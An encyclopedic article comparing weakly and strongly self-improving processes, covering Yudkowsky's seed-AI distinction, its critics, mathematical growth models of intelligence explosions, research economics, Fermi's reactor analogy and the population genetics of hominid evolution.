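# Strongly and weakly self-improving processes: natural selection, culture and seed AI compared

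## The distinction and where it comes from

A self-improving process is one in which earlier improvements help to produce later ones. In 2002 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided such processes into two kinds. In a weakly self-improving process, something of roughly constant ability works on a growing store of material, and additions to the store make further additions easier. In physics, for example, Newton's mechanics made a great deal of later work possible, but the physicists of 1900 had much the same brains as those of 1700. In a strongly self-improving process, improvements also raise the ability of whatever makes them. The usual example is a hypothetical AI program that rewrites the part of itself that writes programs, after which the new version does the next rewrite.

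There are few precedents for how fast such an AI would advance. The obvious ones are the evolution of the human mind and the growth of human knowledge, and Yudkowsky classed both as weakly self-improving. If he was right, their histories are a poor guide to what a strongly self-improving machine would do, and estimates of its speed based on them may be too high or too low.

### From Good's explosion to the seed AI

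The hope of a machine that improves itself is as old as AI research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem to study, as Hall recounts in *Self-improving AI* (2007). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He made the prediction in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), and returned to the idea six years later in the version people quote.

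In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers took this argument as the basic case for a technological "singularity". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. He called the first of them the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this proviso, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

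Good gave no reason to think that each machine would be better than the last by any particular margin, or that the designs would come at any particular pace, so a reader may accept his entire argument and still expect a slow explosion. Chalmers later named one premise that would help to fill this gap, the "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The economist Tom Cunningham quotes it in his collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

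Yudkowsky's version of the idea starts from a lower level of intelligence. He was already using the term "seed AI" in May 2000, when he announced a long paper on how to build one in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The Foresight Institute's notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, included his description of a seed AI as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined it more fully as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", where recursive self-improvement means a loop in which the improved system makes the next improvement.

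Good's machine already surpasses every human when it begins to improve itself, whereas a seed AI helps build itself from well below that level. Its programmers start with crude subsystems that form a complete mind, and the AI uses whatever intelligence it has, however slight, to improve those subsystems. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the human brain, most of which evolved before there was any deliberate thought to help. As he described it, the method still requires solving the problem of general intelligence. It yields nothing until there is some intelligence to use, and true recursive self-improvement begins only after the AI has general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design.

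### Improver and content base

Yudkowsky wrote the text as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It appeared in print five years later, in 2007, on pages 389 to 501 of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Most of those pages set out a theory of the human mind. The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement takes up a few paragraphs near the end, in Part III.

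It rests on dividing a process in two. The *improver* is whatever finds and makes the improvements. The *content base* is the store of material it works on. In these terms Yudkowsky gave two definitions:

- A **weakly self-improving process** has "an external improving process with roughly constant characteristic intelligence", and a content base in which positive feedback takes place under the action of that improver.
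- A **strongly self-improving process** has a content base whose gains exert "direct positive feedback on the intelligence" of the improver itself.

Both definitions include positive feedback, so a weakly self-improving process can accelerate for a very long time. It is called weak because improvements in its content lead to further improvements in content but leave the improver unchanged.

Yudkowsky held that development had sped up since the hominid family split from the other primates because earlier adaptations gave natural selection more to work with, not because selection had become any smarter. Each adaptation for intelligence or language made new designs possible and tended to increase the selection pressure for more of both. Selection still worked by differential reproduction, without foresight. He allowed that the "evolution of evolvability", the tendency of genomes to become easier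 to improve, makes this picture somewhat less crude, but he did not think it a substitute for intelligent design.

His account of culture has the same structure. A change in the brain started the growth of human knowledge, which has not yet had time to change the brain significantly. The growth is self-reinforcing because "acquiring new knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge". Here the brain is the improver and knowledge is the content base, and the classification depends entirely on the claim that the brain has stayed "essentially constant".

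Yudkowsky said that fully recursive self-enhancement has no analogue in any known process, so for the strong case he could describe only a mechanism. Suppose that an AI improves the way it searches its own memory. The AI is now a cause of that component, along with its programmers. If the programmers or the AI later make the AI more intelligent overall, it may be able to improve its memory search again. Yudkowsky called the AI's becoming a cause of its own parts "self-encapsulation". He cautioned that a second round of improvement need not make a third possible, and that if the AI has taken over only a few small components, the extra gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve themselves.

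The effect of self-improvement also depends on the level at which it acts. Ordinary learning improves a mind's expertise. A mind that could apply deliberate thought to its own routine operations, such as forming concepts, would improve the talents on which expertise depends. Those talents depend in turn on computational machinery, and a mind that could redesign this machinery would improve both its talents and its expertise. Yudkowsky thought that each deeper level would take more intelligence to improve than the one before. Strong self-improvement therefore comes in degrees, and an AI could meet the definition with an effect too small to notice.

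### What follows about exponential growth

The conclusion Yudkowsky drew from the distinction is narrower than its reputation suggests. He took the growth of culture to be exponential, but held that this record gives neither an exponential lower bound on a seed AI's early growth nor an exponential upper bound on its later growth. A lower bound would guarantee that the AI grows at least as fast as some exponential curve, and an upper bound would guarantee that it never outgrows one.

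The analogy between culture and seed AI fails because their improvers differ. Human intelligence was already powerful when culture took off, and it did not change afterwards. A seed AI's improver starts out very weak and then changes, so progress may be much slower than culture's at first and faster once the improver is strong. Both remain possible, and nothing has yet shown that AI progress will be fast.

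Yudkowsky warned that "[w]e cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", and he called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He also sketched stages by which the work might pass from programmers to machine, with humans doing nearly all of it in the early ones. He had good reason to be cautious. Hall describes how half a century of attempts at self-improving programs had produced systems that stalled at a disappointing level, so regularly that many researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy".

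Hall's reply to those researchers shows what the negative conclusion rules out. He argued that science has no visible upper limit, that science and technology have improved themselves along an exponential trend, and that a machine of human-level intelligence could be made to emulate the whole scientific community. Nothing in Yudkowsky's chapter challenges this as an argument that self-improvement need not hit a ceiling. The exponential trend, however, comes from a community of people whose brains stayed the same. It would carry over to a machine that did the same work in the same way, but extending it to a machine that was also redesigning itself would require a separate argument.

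Yudkowsky gave separate arguments in the next section of the chapter. He asked whether climbing one rung of a ladder reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next, which he called the ladder question. If it does, one improvement triggers another, and the eventual effect can be far larger than the cause. He added that transistors run far faster than neurons and that an AI can acquire more hardware. He also thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limits of intelligence fell exactly at the human level. He concluded that there was no reason to expect AI to stay in the human range for long, and he found it hard to believe that any limit would hold strongly self-improving processes to the pace of weakly self-improving ones.

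These claims are bolder and have weaker support. The point about coincidence is persuasive, but it concerns where progress stops and gives little evidence of how quickly it gets there. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know at what point an AI could continue without human help, and that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur after this point is reached".

### Where the improver ends

The definitions look clean on the page. They depend on being able to tell the improver from the content, and people were arguing about that before the chapter was finished. In February 2002 Goertzel, an AI researcher as well as the book's co-editor, was discussing milestones for seed AI on a mailing list called SL4. He proposed three levels of self-modification, taking the brain as his model:

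1. The low-level learning mechanisms stay fixed, while the brain learns and modifies its higher-level methods of learning and of representing knowledge. This is the ordinary human condition.
2. The brain can change its own chemistry, for instance by adding new neurotransmitters or altering how its neurons conduct.
3. The brain can rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons and synapses with quite different structures.

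Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, replied on 27 February with a draft of his passage on weak and strong processes and applied his distinction to the list. Level 1, which he equated with learning, was weak. Levels 2 and 3 were strong, and the difference between them seemed to him like that between deliberately modifying one's cognitive content and deliberately modifying one's source code. The draft also includes a qualification that the chapter leaves implicit, which is that the improvers in the weak cases did not increase in power "during the timespan considered". Whether an improver's power counts as constant therefore depends on the period, and an improver that stays constant for a century may not do so for a million years.

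Goertzel's level 1 includes learned changes to the methods of learning as well as the accumulation of facts. A person who has learned algebra, or the habit of running controlled experiments, is better at finding things out than one who has not. Yudkowsky classed all of this as weak, which put such methods in the content base and left only the biological brain as the improver. This line is defensible, but drawing it elsewhere would make human culture look much more strongly self-improving.

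Christian Szegedy, then a mathematician in Bonn, raised a different objection within half an hour. In a reply under the same heading, Szegedy (2002) complained that Goertzel was mixing up conditions on the physical substrate with conditions on abstract structure. Almost any reasonably rich system can compute whatever another can, so two substrates differ only in efficiency. Szegedy said that to show the three levels differ, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks and demonstrate a gap in how efficiently systems at each level perform them. He doubted that anyone could prove such a result, because lower bounds on running time are very hard to establish. Requiring a proof is too strict, since one can observe that one machine is faster than another without proving that it must be. But Szegedy was right that we can conclude little from depth alone. The important thing is how much more able the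 improver becomes, and efficiency is a large part of that.

A month later, Goertzel (2002) came round to a similar view in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*. He compared learning a new way of thinking with having a chip for fast arithmetic implanted in the brain. Although the chip seems the more fundamental change, both let a person do what was impossible before, and Goertzel decided that the difference was "mainly one of extent". His one remaining reason to care about the depth of a change was that a finite system that never alters its basic components will eventually reach a ceiling.

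Goertzel (2011) gave a sharper example, with two imagined AI systems, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*. System B has ten cognitive processes built into its architecture. System A is a simple operating system for cognitive agents, loaded with ten agents that do the same work as B's processes. If B improves one of its processes, it has modified its infrastructure, so the change counts as self-programming. The same improvement in A counts as ordinary learning, purely because the designers drew the boundary of the infrastructure in a different place.

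Goertzel's remedy was to make the notion a matter of degree. For a feature *x* of a system, over a period *T*, he proposed:

self-programming(*x*, *T*) = amount of learning about *x* during *T* × intelligence-criticality of *x* during *T*

A feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the intelligence of the whole system. The location of the code no longer matters, so a learned habit on which all of a system's reasoning depends is more intelligence-critical than a line of low-level code that affects nothing. The formula is hard to apply because it needs a measure of intelligence and a way to compare a system with near-copies of itself, and Goertzel presented it as rough. But it does turn a dispute about labels into a question that evidence could in principle answer. In Yudkowsky's terms, the question is how much a given gain in the content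 changes the improver's ability to make the next gain.

### The wording of 2006

Yudkowsky revised his claims in July 2006, before the chapter was published, in response to a message from Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*. Baum held that culture improves thinking itself and saw no real distinction between the two kinds of process. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) kept the definitions but weakened his historical claims. He would no longer call the growth of human culture "exponential", only "accelerating", and he was not sure that even "accelerating" described the last seven million years of hominid history. Hominids had crossed some critical threshold, but he knew of no evidence that their progress towards it had accelerated.

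He also withdrew the unqualified statement that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process, and replaced it with the belief that one ought to be able to build "some classes of minds that are strongly self-improving". In 2002 he had written that the elements of the content base interact "synergetically", but he now considered that word a synonym for "magically" because it names an effect without explaining it.

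The retreat over culture does little to weaken the argument about bounds, which depends only on the improver being constant, and it was constant whatever curve culture followed. The doubt about hominids is more serious. A weakly self-improving process, by definition, has positive feedback within its content base, and the supposed acceleration of hominid evolution was the visible sign of that feedback. Without that acceleration, hominid evolution may have been a constant improver working through material that gave it no special help. Or the feedback may have been real, but each further step was harder by about as much as the earlier steps had made it easier. Yudkowsky's wording cannot distinguish these cases, which requires a quantitative model.

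He answered Baum's complaint that there was no real distinction with what he called a cheap shot, a challenge to think your neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz. No amount of learning will do that, but an AI might move to a faster machine. "The further down you reach, the more power," he wrote. He supposed that equally large improvements were possible in the brain's built-in programming, though he admitted that these were harder to illustrate. The reply establishes that some gains are beyond the reach of human learning, but it doesn't address how quickly an AI would find them.

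### Questions for classifying a case

Later writers took up only part of this vocabulary. Cunningham traces the terms for self-improving AI and its consequences from Good to June 2026, and finds that most were coined once and never used again. "Recursive self-improvement", which he quotes from Yudkowsky's chapter, is among the few that caught on. "Weakly" and "strongly self-improving" are not in his list. "Recursive self-improvement" has meanwhile come to cover more kinds of process. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, and a "prosaic" one, in which the AI laboratories' productivity speeds up in a compounding way. In the prosaic version the improver is a company of people and machines, and one could easily call it "recursive" without asking which part of the company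 is getting better at what.

The older distinction is useful here because it makes us ask that question. It leads to five questions we can ask about any case, whether it involves genes or software.

1. *What is the improver?* It is whatever finds the improvements, which may not be the thing that carries them. Hominids carried theirs, but natural selection did the finding.
2. *What is the content base?* Goertzel's two systems are a warning that the answer can depend on the description. One should fix the boundary before looking at the growth curve, or it becomes tempting to call every fast process strong.
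3. *Do gains in the content reach the improver, and how deep do they go?* They may stop at skills and methods, or go on to the learning mechanism, or to the hardware beneath it.
4. *How strongly do they act?* A gain can reach the improver and make next to no difference to it. The test is the ladder question: whether the improver becomes enough better to find the next gain of the same size without outside help.
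5. *How soon do they arrive?* Culture may in time alter the human brain through natural selection. Yudkowsky put the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years, long enough for selection to shift existing tendencies but hardly long enough for it to build a complex new adaptation. A loop that takes that long to close is open for the purposes of anyone studying a single century.

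## What growth each kind of process can produce

"Weak" and "strong" describe only how the parts of a process are connected, not how fast it grows. In a simple model, either kind of process can grow very slowly or explosively. The model is an illustration made for this reference, and neither Yudkowsky nor the economists discussed below put the matter in quite this form.

Let *C* be the size of the content base and *I* the ability of the improver, and suppose that the content grows at the rate

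dC/dt = I · C^a

The exponent *a* describes how the content base affects its own growth. If *a* is positive, earlier gains make later ones easier. If it is negative, each gain makes the next one harder, as when prospectors take the nearest gold first. In a weak process *I* stays constant. In a strong one it rises with the content, and the simplest way to write this is I = C^b, with *b* above zero. Substituting gives

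dC/dt = C^(a + b)

The only effect of the feedback to the improver is therefore to add *b* to the exponent, for a total of *p*. If *p* is below 1, the content grows as a power of time. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning it outruns every exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. If C starts at 1, the solution for any *p* other than 1 is C = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)), and for *p* above 1, C reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1).

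| *a* | *b* | Total exponent | Result, starting from C = 1 and I = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | about 4.6 at t = 10 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | about 6.3 at t = 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 36 at t = 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | about 22,000 at t = 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | infinite at t = 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | infinite at t = 2 |

With *a* = 0.5 and no feedback to the improver, C = (1 + t/2)^2, which is 36 at t = 10. Adding feedback with *b* = 1 makes C reach infinity at t = 2. This is the contrast people usually have in mind. But with *a* = −1, adding feedback with *b* = 0.5 raises C at t = 10 only from 4.6 to 6.3. That process meets Yudkowsky's definition of strong self-improvement, though an observer might not notice. With *a* = 1.5, a weak process reaches infinity at t = 2 even though its improver never gets better.

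Feedback always makes a process grow faster than it would without feedback. But a strongly self-improving process may still be slow, or slower than a different process that is only weakly self-improving.

The last two rows of the table describe identical curves, so even a complete record of growth cannot show whether the improver changed without an examination of the improver itself. The value of *a* is similarly ambiguous because it combines the help that old content gives with the growing difficulty of finding more. If hominid evolution did not accelerate, *a* was about zero or lower, but the curve alone cannot separate the two effects.

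The model also illustrates Yudkowsky's argument that the growth of culture sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on that of a seed AI. Suppose a weak and a strong process both have *a* = 0.5, and the strong one has *b* = 1 but starts with an improver only a hundredth as able as the weak one's. At t = 100, the weak process has reached 2,601 and the strong one has reached 4. The strong process catches up at t = 198, when both are at 10,000, and becomes infinite at t = 200.

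### One-off gains and weak loops

This kind of growth requires gains that feed back repeatedly. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 annually. If he spends the $500, his total earnings after *t* years are 100,500t dollars instead of 100,000t, so they still grow linearly. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80% of the 5% interest, his holding grows exponentially, as 100,000 · e^(0.04t). Reinvesting 0.1% of his income would also create a feedback loop, but it would take so long to matter that any stronger loop would outpace it.

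The economist Robin Hanson objected, in the discussion under the post, that factors can encourage one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs "won't hockey-stick". He added recursion to a process that grows as y = F(t) by rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y), so that the rate of growth depends on accumulated progress instead of time. With y = t^2, this gives dy/dt = y^2 and y reaches infinity in a finite time, but if the original curve has gone flat, growth stops accelerating.

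### Research economics and the changed exponent

Economists have a similar equation for research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the models of the day conflicted with the record of the industrialised economies, and proposed a modified one. In its general form his equation for the growth of ideas is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers "stepping on toes" by duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 41%. The positive number β represents "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

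The older models set the exponent on *A* at exactly 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that a growing population should then bring ever faster growth in income per head, which did not happen in the twentieth century. He required the exponent to be below 1. It may still be positive, so that old discoveries make new ones easier, or negative, so that they make new ones harder, but in both cases a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. With λ = 1, the long-run growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of the research population divided by β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers rises by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers then stops rising, technology grows as the square of time, as in the table's third row, and its percentage growth rate falls.

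Jones's equation with a fixed number of human researchers is therefore a weak process with *a* = 1 − β. More people can speed it up, and growth can be hyperbolic if technology determines the size of the population, as in Michael Kremer's model of world population.

AI labour changes the exponent more directly. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the step in a paper of August 2026. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, supposes that AI systems can do research as well as people, and lets *A* measure their efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing. The labour force is then the amount of computing, which we can write as *Z*, multiplied by *A*. Putting L = Z · A into the equation gives

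dA/dt = δ · Z^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent has gone from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, so *b* in the simple model equals λ. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from each gain outweighs the extra difficulty of the next. Suppose β is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 0.5. With AI researchers who never duplicate work (λ = 1), it is 1.5, and growth reaches infinity in finite time. If λ is 0.4, the exponent is 0.9, so growth follows roughly the tenth power of time and never becomes exponential. These results are for a fixed amount of computing, and more hardware would add to the growth.

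Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because it concerns more work of the same quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also spend effort on becoming more intelligent. The bound depends on the assumption that AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops that assumption and objects that Jones's equation lets more researchers substitute for more talented ones without limit. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits research into interdependent tasks. Progress then requires AI both to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can do and to take over more of the remaining tasks, and the slower of the two limits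 the rate of progress.

Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Tadepalli, like Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson before, uses it for the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest case, this is λ/β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the returns to research effort are 2. With the two values exchanged, they are 0.7 and 0.5. Both measures exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but away from that threshold a figure for one is wrong for the other. From here on, *r* means the returns to research effort. When it is below 1, technology still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls.

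### Between exponential and infinite

If growth always depends on a power of *A*, then everything faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord shows that this is an accident of using powers. Let progress follow any rule dA/dt = f(A). At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A₀* to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

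If f(A) stays positive as A grows and the integral is finite, the process reaches infinity at a finite date. For f(A) = A^1.5 and a start at 1, the integral is 2, which agrees with the table. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, because exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

If f(A) = A · log(A), the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the process eventually grows faster than any exponential, but the integral is still infinite. The solution is a double exponential, which is an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Ord thinks such a rule could arise if *A* counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor associated with the "singularity", earlier preferred this form for much the same reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite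 world could yield infinite knowledge.

In continuous equations, the gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is narrow. An exponent of 1.001 is enough to produce an infinity, but in the simple model it arrives only at t = 1,000. At t = 10 the process has reached about 23,200, against about 22,000 for a plain exponential, and no realistic measurement would separate them. An increasing growth rate doesn't imply an infinity either. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow Ord's curve e^(0.05t²), which is finite at all times.

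Nobody in this debate seems to expect a literal infinity. The model must fail by the date at which it predicts one, and the practical question is how much growth occurs before it fails.

### The time it takes to go round

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately contributing to further improvement. But an AI company has to train a model before that model can help develop the next one. Ord therefore counts cycles of improvement and calls the length of each cycle the generation time.

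A process with a fixed generation time cannot reach infinity in finite time, because it makes only a finite number of finite steps. In the continuous model, the rule f(A) = A^2, starting from 1, reaches infinity at t = 1. If the same rule applies once per unit of time, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the next is above three million. This growth is doubly exponential but still finite at every step. A lower limit on the generation time has the same effect, however short the limit is.

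A stepwise process must meet two conditions to reach infinity in finite time. First, the generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Second, the gains must add up without limit, though each one may be smaller than the last. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the *n*th trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^A. *A* grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity in finite time, because the sum of 1/n has no limit. If the *n*th trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to *A*, then *A* reaches infinity after about 101 units of time.

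Generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, is different from doubling time, which is how long output takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles its output has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If the gain per trip keeps growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Output then grows faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. Ord concludes that this is the outcome to expect by default, although it is an unusual case in the continuous equations.

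His reason is that real loops take some minimum time. He estimates decades for a successor to today's chip-making lithography, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for a new scaffold (the code and prompts that turn a model into an agent). *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, gives a similar ordering, with software improvements among the fastest and building chip factories among the slowest. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless something slower also changes.

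If the generation time falls to a floor and each trip around the loop still adds the same percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a new, steeper exponential. For example, a loop that adds 10% per trip grows 10% a year at one trip a year and about 214% a year at one trip a month. Growth during the transition would be faster than exponential, and extrapolating from it would wrongly predict infinite growth. Ord also expects a later phase when growth slows as the technology nears some ceiling. He does not find this conclusion reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

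### Fermi's pile

Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a cycle can matter when the gain per cycle is tiny. On 2 December 1942, as Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Fermi's team at the University of Chicago withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a pile of uranium and graphite bricks until the reaction sustained itself. Such a reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

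The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were "delayed", released later by the decay of the fragments of split atoms. The rest were "prompt", released as soon as an atom split. Counting only prompt neutrons, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could not keep going without the delayed ones, which limited how fast it could grow. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

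At a gain of 0.06% per cycle, one doubling takes about 1,155 cycles, whichever neutrons are responsible. Fermi's pile doubled 14 times in 28 minutes, so its average cycle must have lasted about a tenth of a second. In the prompt case, a cycle would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Both reactions are exponential, since neither *k* nor the cycle time changes, but only the slower one leaves time to put the rod back.

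Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. He used the pile to sort opinions about AI into three groups. In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1. In a "combustion", it is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the world economy. In an "explosion", prompt *k* is far above 1, because the AI can reinvest its gains at once by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. The groups disagree about both the gain per cycle and the length of a cycle, and someone can expect large gains without expecting short cycles.

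### Whether the gains keep coming

The proportionality thesis is that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats it as the most crucial assumption in Good's argument. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If generation time is fixed, intelligence grows exponentially. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years.

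The thesis may fail because returns diminish. In one case Chalmers considered, a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the compounded total never exceeds the starting point by more than about 21%. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but suspected that gains of 10% would instead bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His evidence was that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. This evidence is weak, because Turing's success also depended on what others had left undiscovered in 1936. A stronger point in Chalmers's favour is that the thesis only has to hold for one line of systems, over enough generations to matter.

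There is also a mathematical argument that an AI's self-improvement would fizzle out. Many problems require searching a space of possibilities that grows exponentially, so each equal step in performance may take several times as much computing as the last. Work *w* then yields an improvement of only log(w). If the AI adds this improvement to its original effort, it gets log(w + log(w)), and further rounds quickly converge. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.

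The arithmetic is right for an AI that applies its effort only once. Suppose instead that it keeps working, at a speed equal to its performance, and that its performance is the logarithm of all the work done so far. Starting again from 1,000 units of work, its performance reaches about 9.1 after 1,000 units of time. A worker whose speed stayed at 1 would have reached 7.6. So feedback helps even here, and progress never stops, though it is very slow, as expected of a strong process with severely diminishing returns.

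Yudkowsky collected evidence on whether returns diminish that severely and found it mixed. Each time a chess program's computing power is multiplied by a given factor, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises by roughly the same amount, which is the logarithmic pattern. But better programming also raised ratings considerably. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was rated about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 at about a fifth of that speed. The chip maker Intel increased its research spending on processors exponentially, and the processors improved exponentially too, with a shorter doubling time than the spending. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers every kind of investment in intelligence.

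The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence as the effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In one of his scenarios, which assumes a very favourable law, effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. In the simple model this means *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, for a total exponent of 2. Bostrom cited the 18-month doublings of hardware and software to support the falling recalcitrance. According to a summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that hardware doubled at that pace while the intelligence it supported grew far more slowly. If so, the exponent Bostrom drew from improvements in computers does not apply to intelligence.

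The disagreement is partly about units. Chalmers notes that for any measure of intelligence on which Good's argument works, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning, as Ord explains, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds. The same chess programs therefore show logarithmic returns to computing power in Elo and much better returns in the odds-based measure. A true infinity would still be infinite on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but whether growth is "exponential" or returns are "diminishing" depends on the scale. Neither scale measures how much better a stronger chess program would be at writing chess programs, which is what *b* stands for.

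## Natural selection and the hominid brain

Yudkowsky's first example of a weakly self-improving process was the evolution of the human mind. The improver is natural selection, and the content base is the genes of the hominids, meaning the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line about seven million years ago (most specialists now say "hominins"). The process is weak only if selection did not become more effective over that period (*b* = 0), even if improvements to the brain became harder to find (a low or negative *a*).

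### A slow and blind improver

Natural selection requires variation and differences in reproduction. Mutation supplies the variation, regardless of what would be useful to the organism, and variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. This process does not draw on the organisms' intelligence, so an early human's ability to plan a hunt did not make a mutation in that human more likely to be useful.

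The procedure is simple enough for biologists to calculate its speed, and Yudkowsky (2007) gave a worked example in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Suppose that carriers of a new gene have 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, which is a large advantage for a single mutation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by about 3% a generation. In a population of 100,000, it has to climb from 1 in 100,000 to 100,000 to 1, which takes about 768 generations, or some 19,000 years at 25 years to a generation. The general formula is

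generations to spread = 2 ln(N) / s

where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the advantage, here 0.03. Most such mutations never get that far. While a new gene has only a few carriers, bad luck can easily wipe it out, and its chance of spreading is only about 2s, or 6% in this case.

Changes that depend on one another take longer still. Suppose that gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also carry gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1% instead of 10%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. For the same reason, complicated organs consist of parts that nearly every member of a species has. In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky supposed that an eye needed five independent genes, each found in 20% of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 would then have a working eye.

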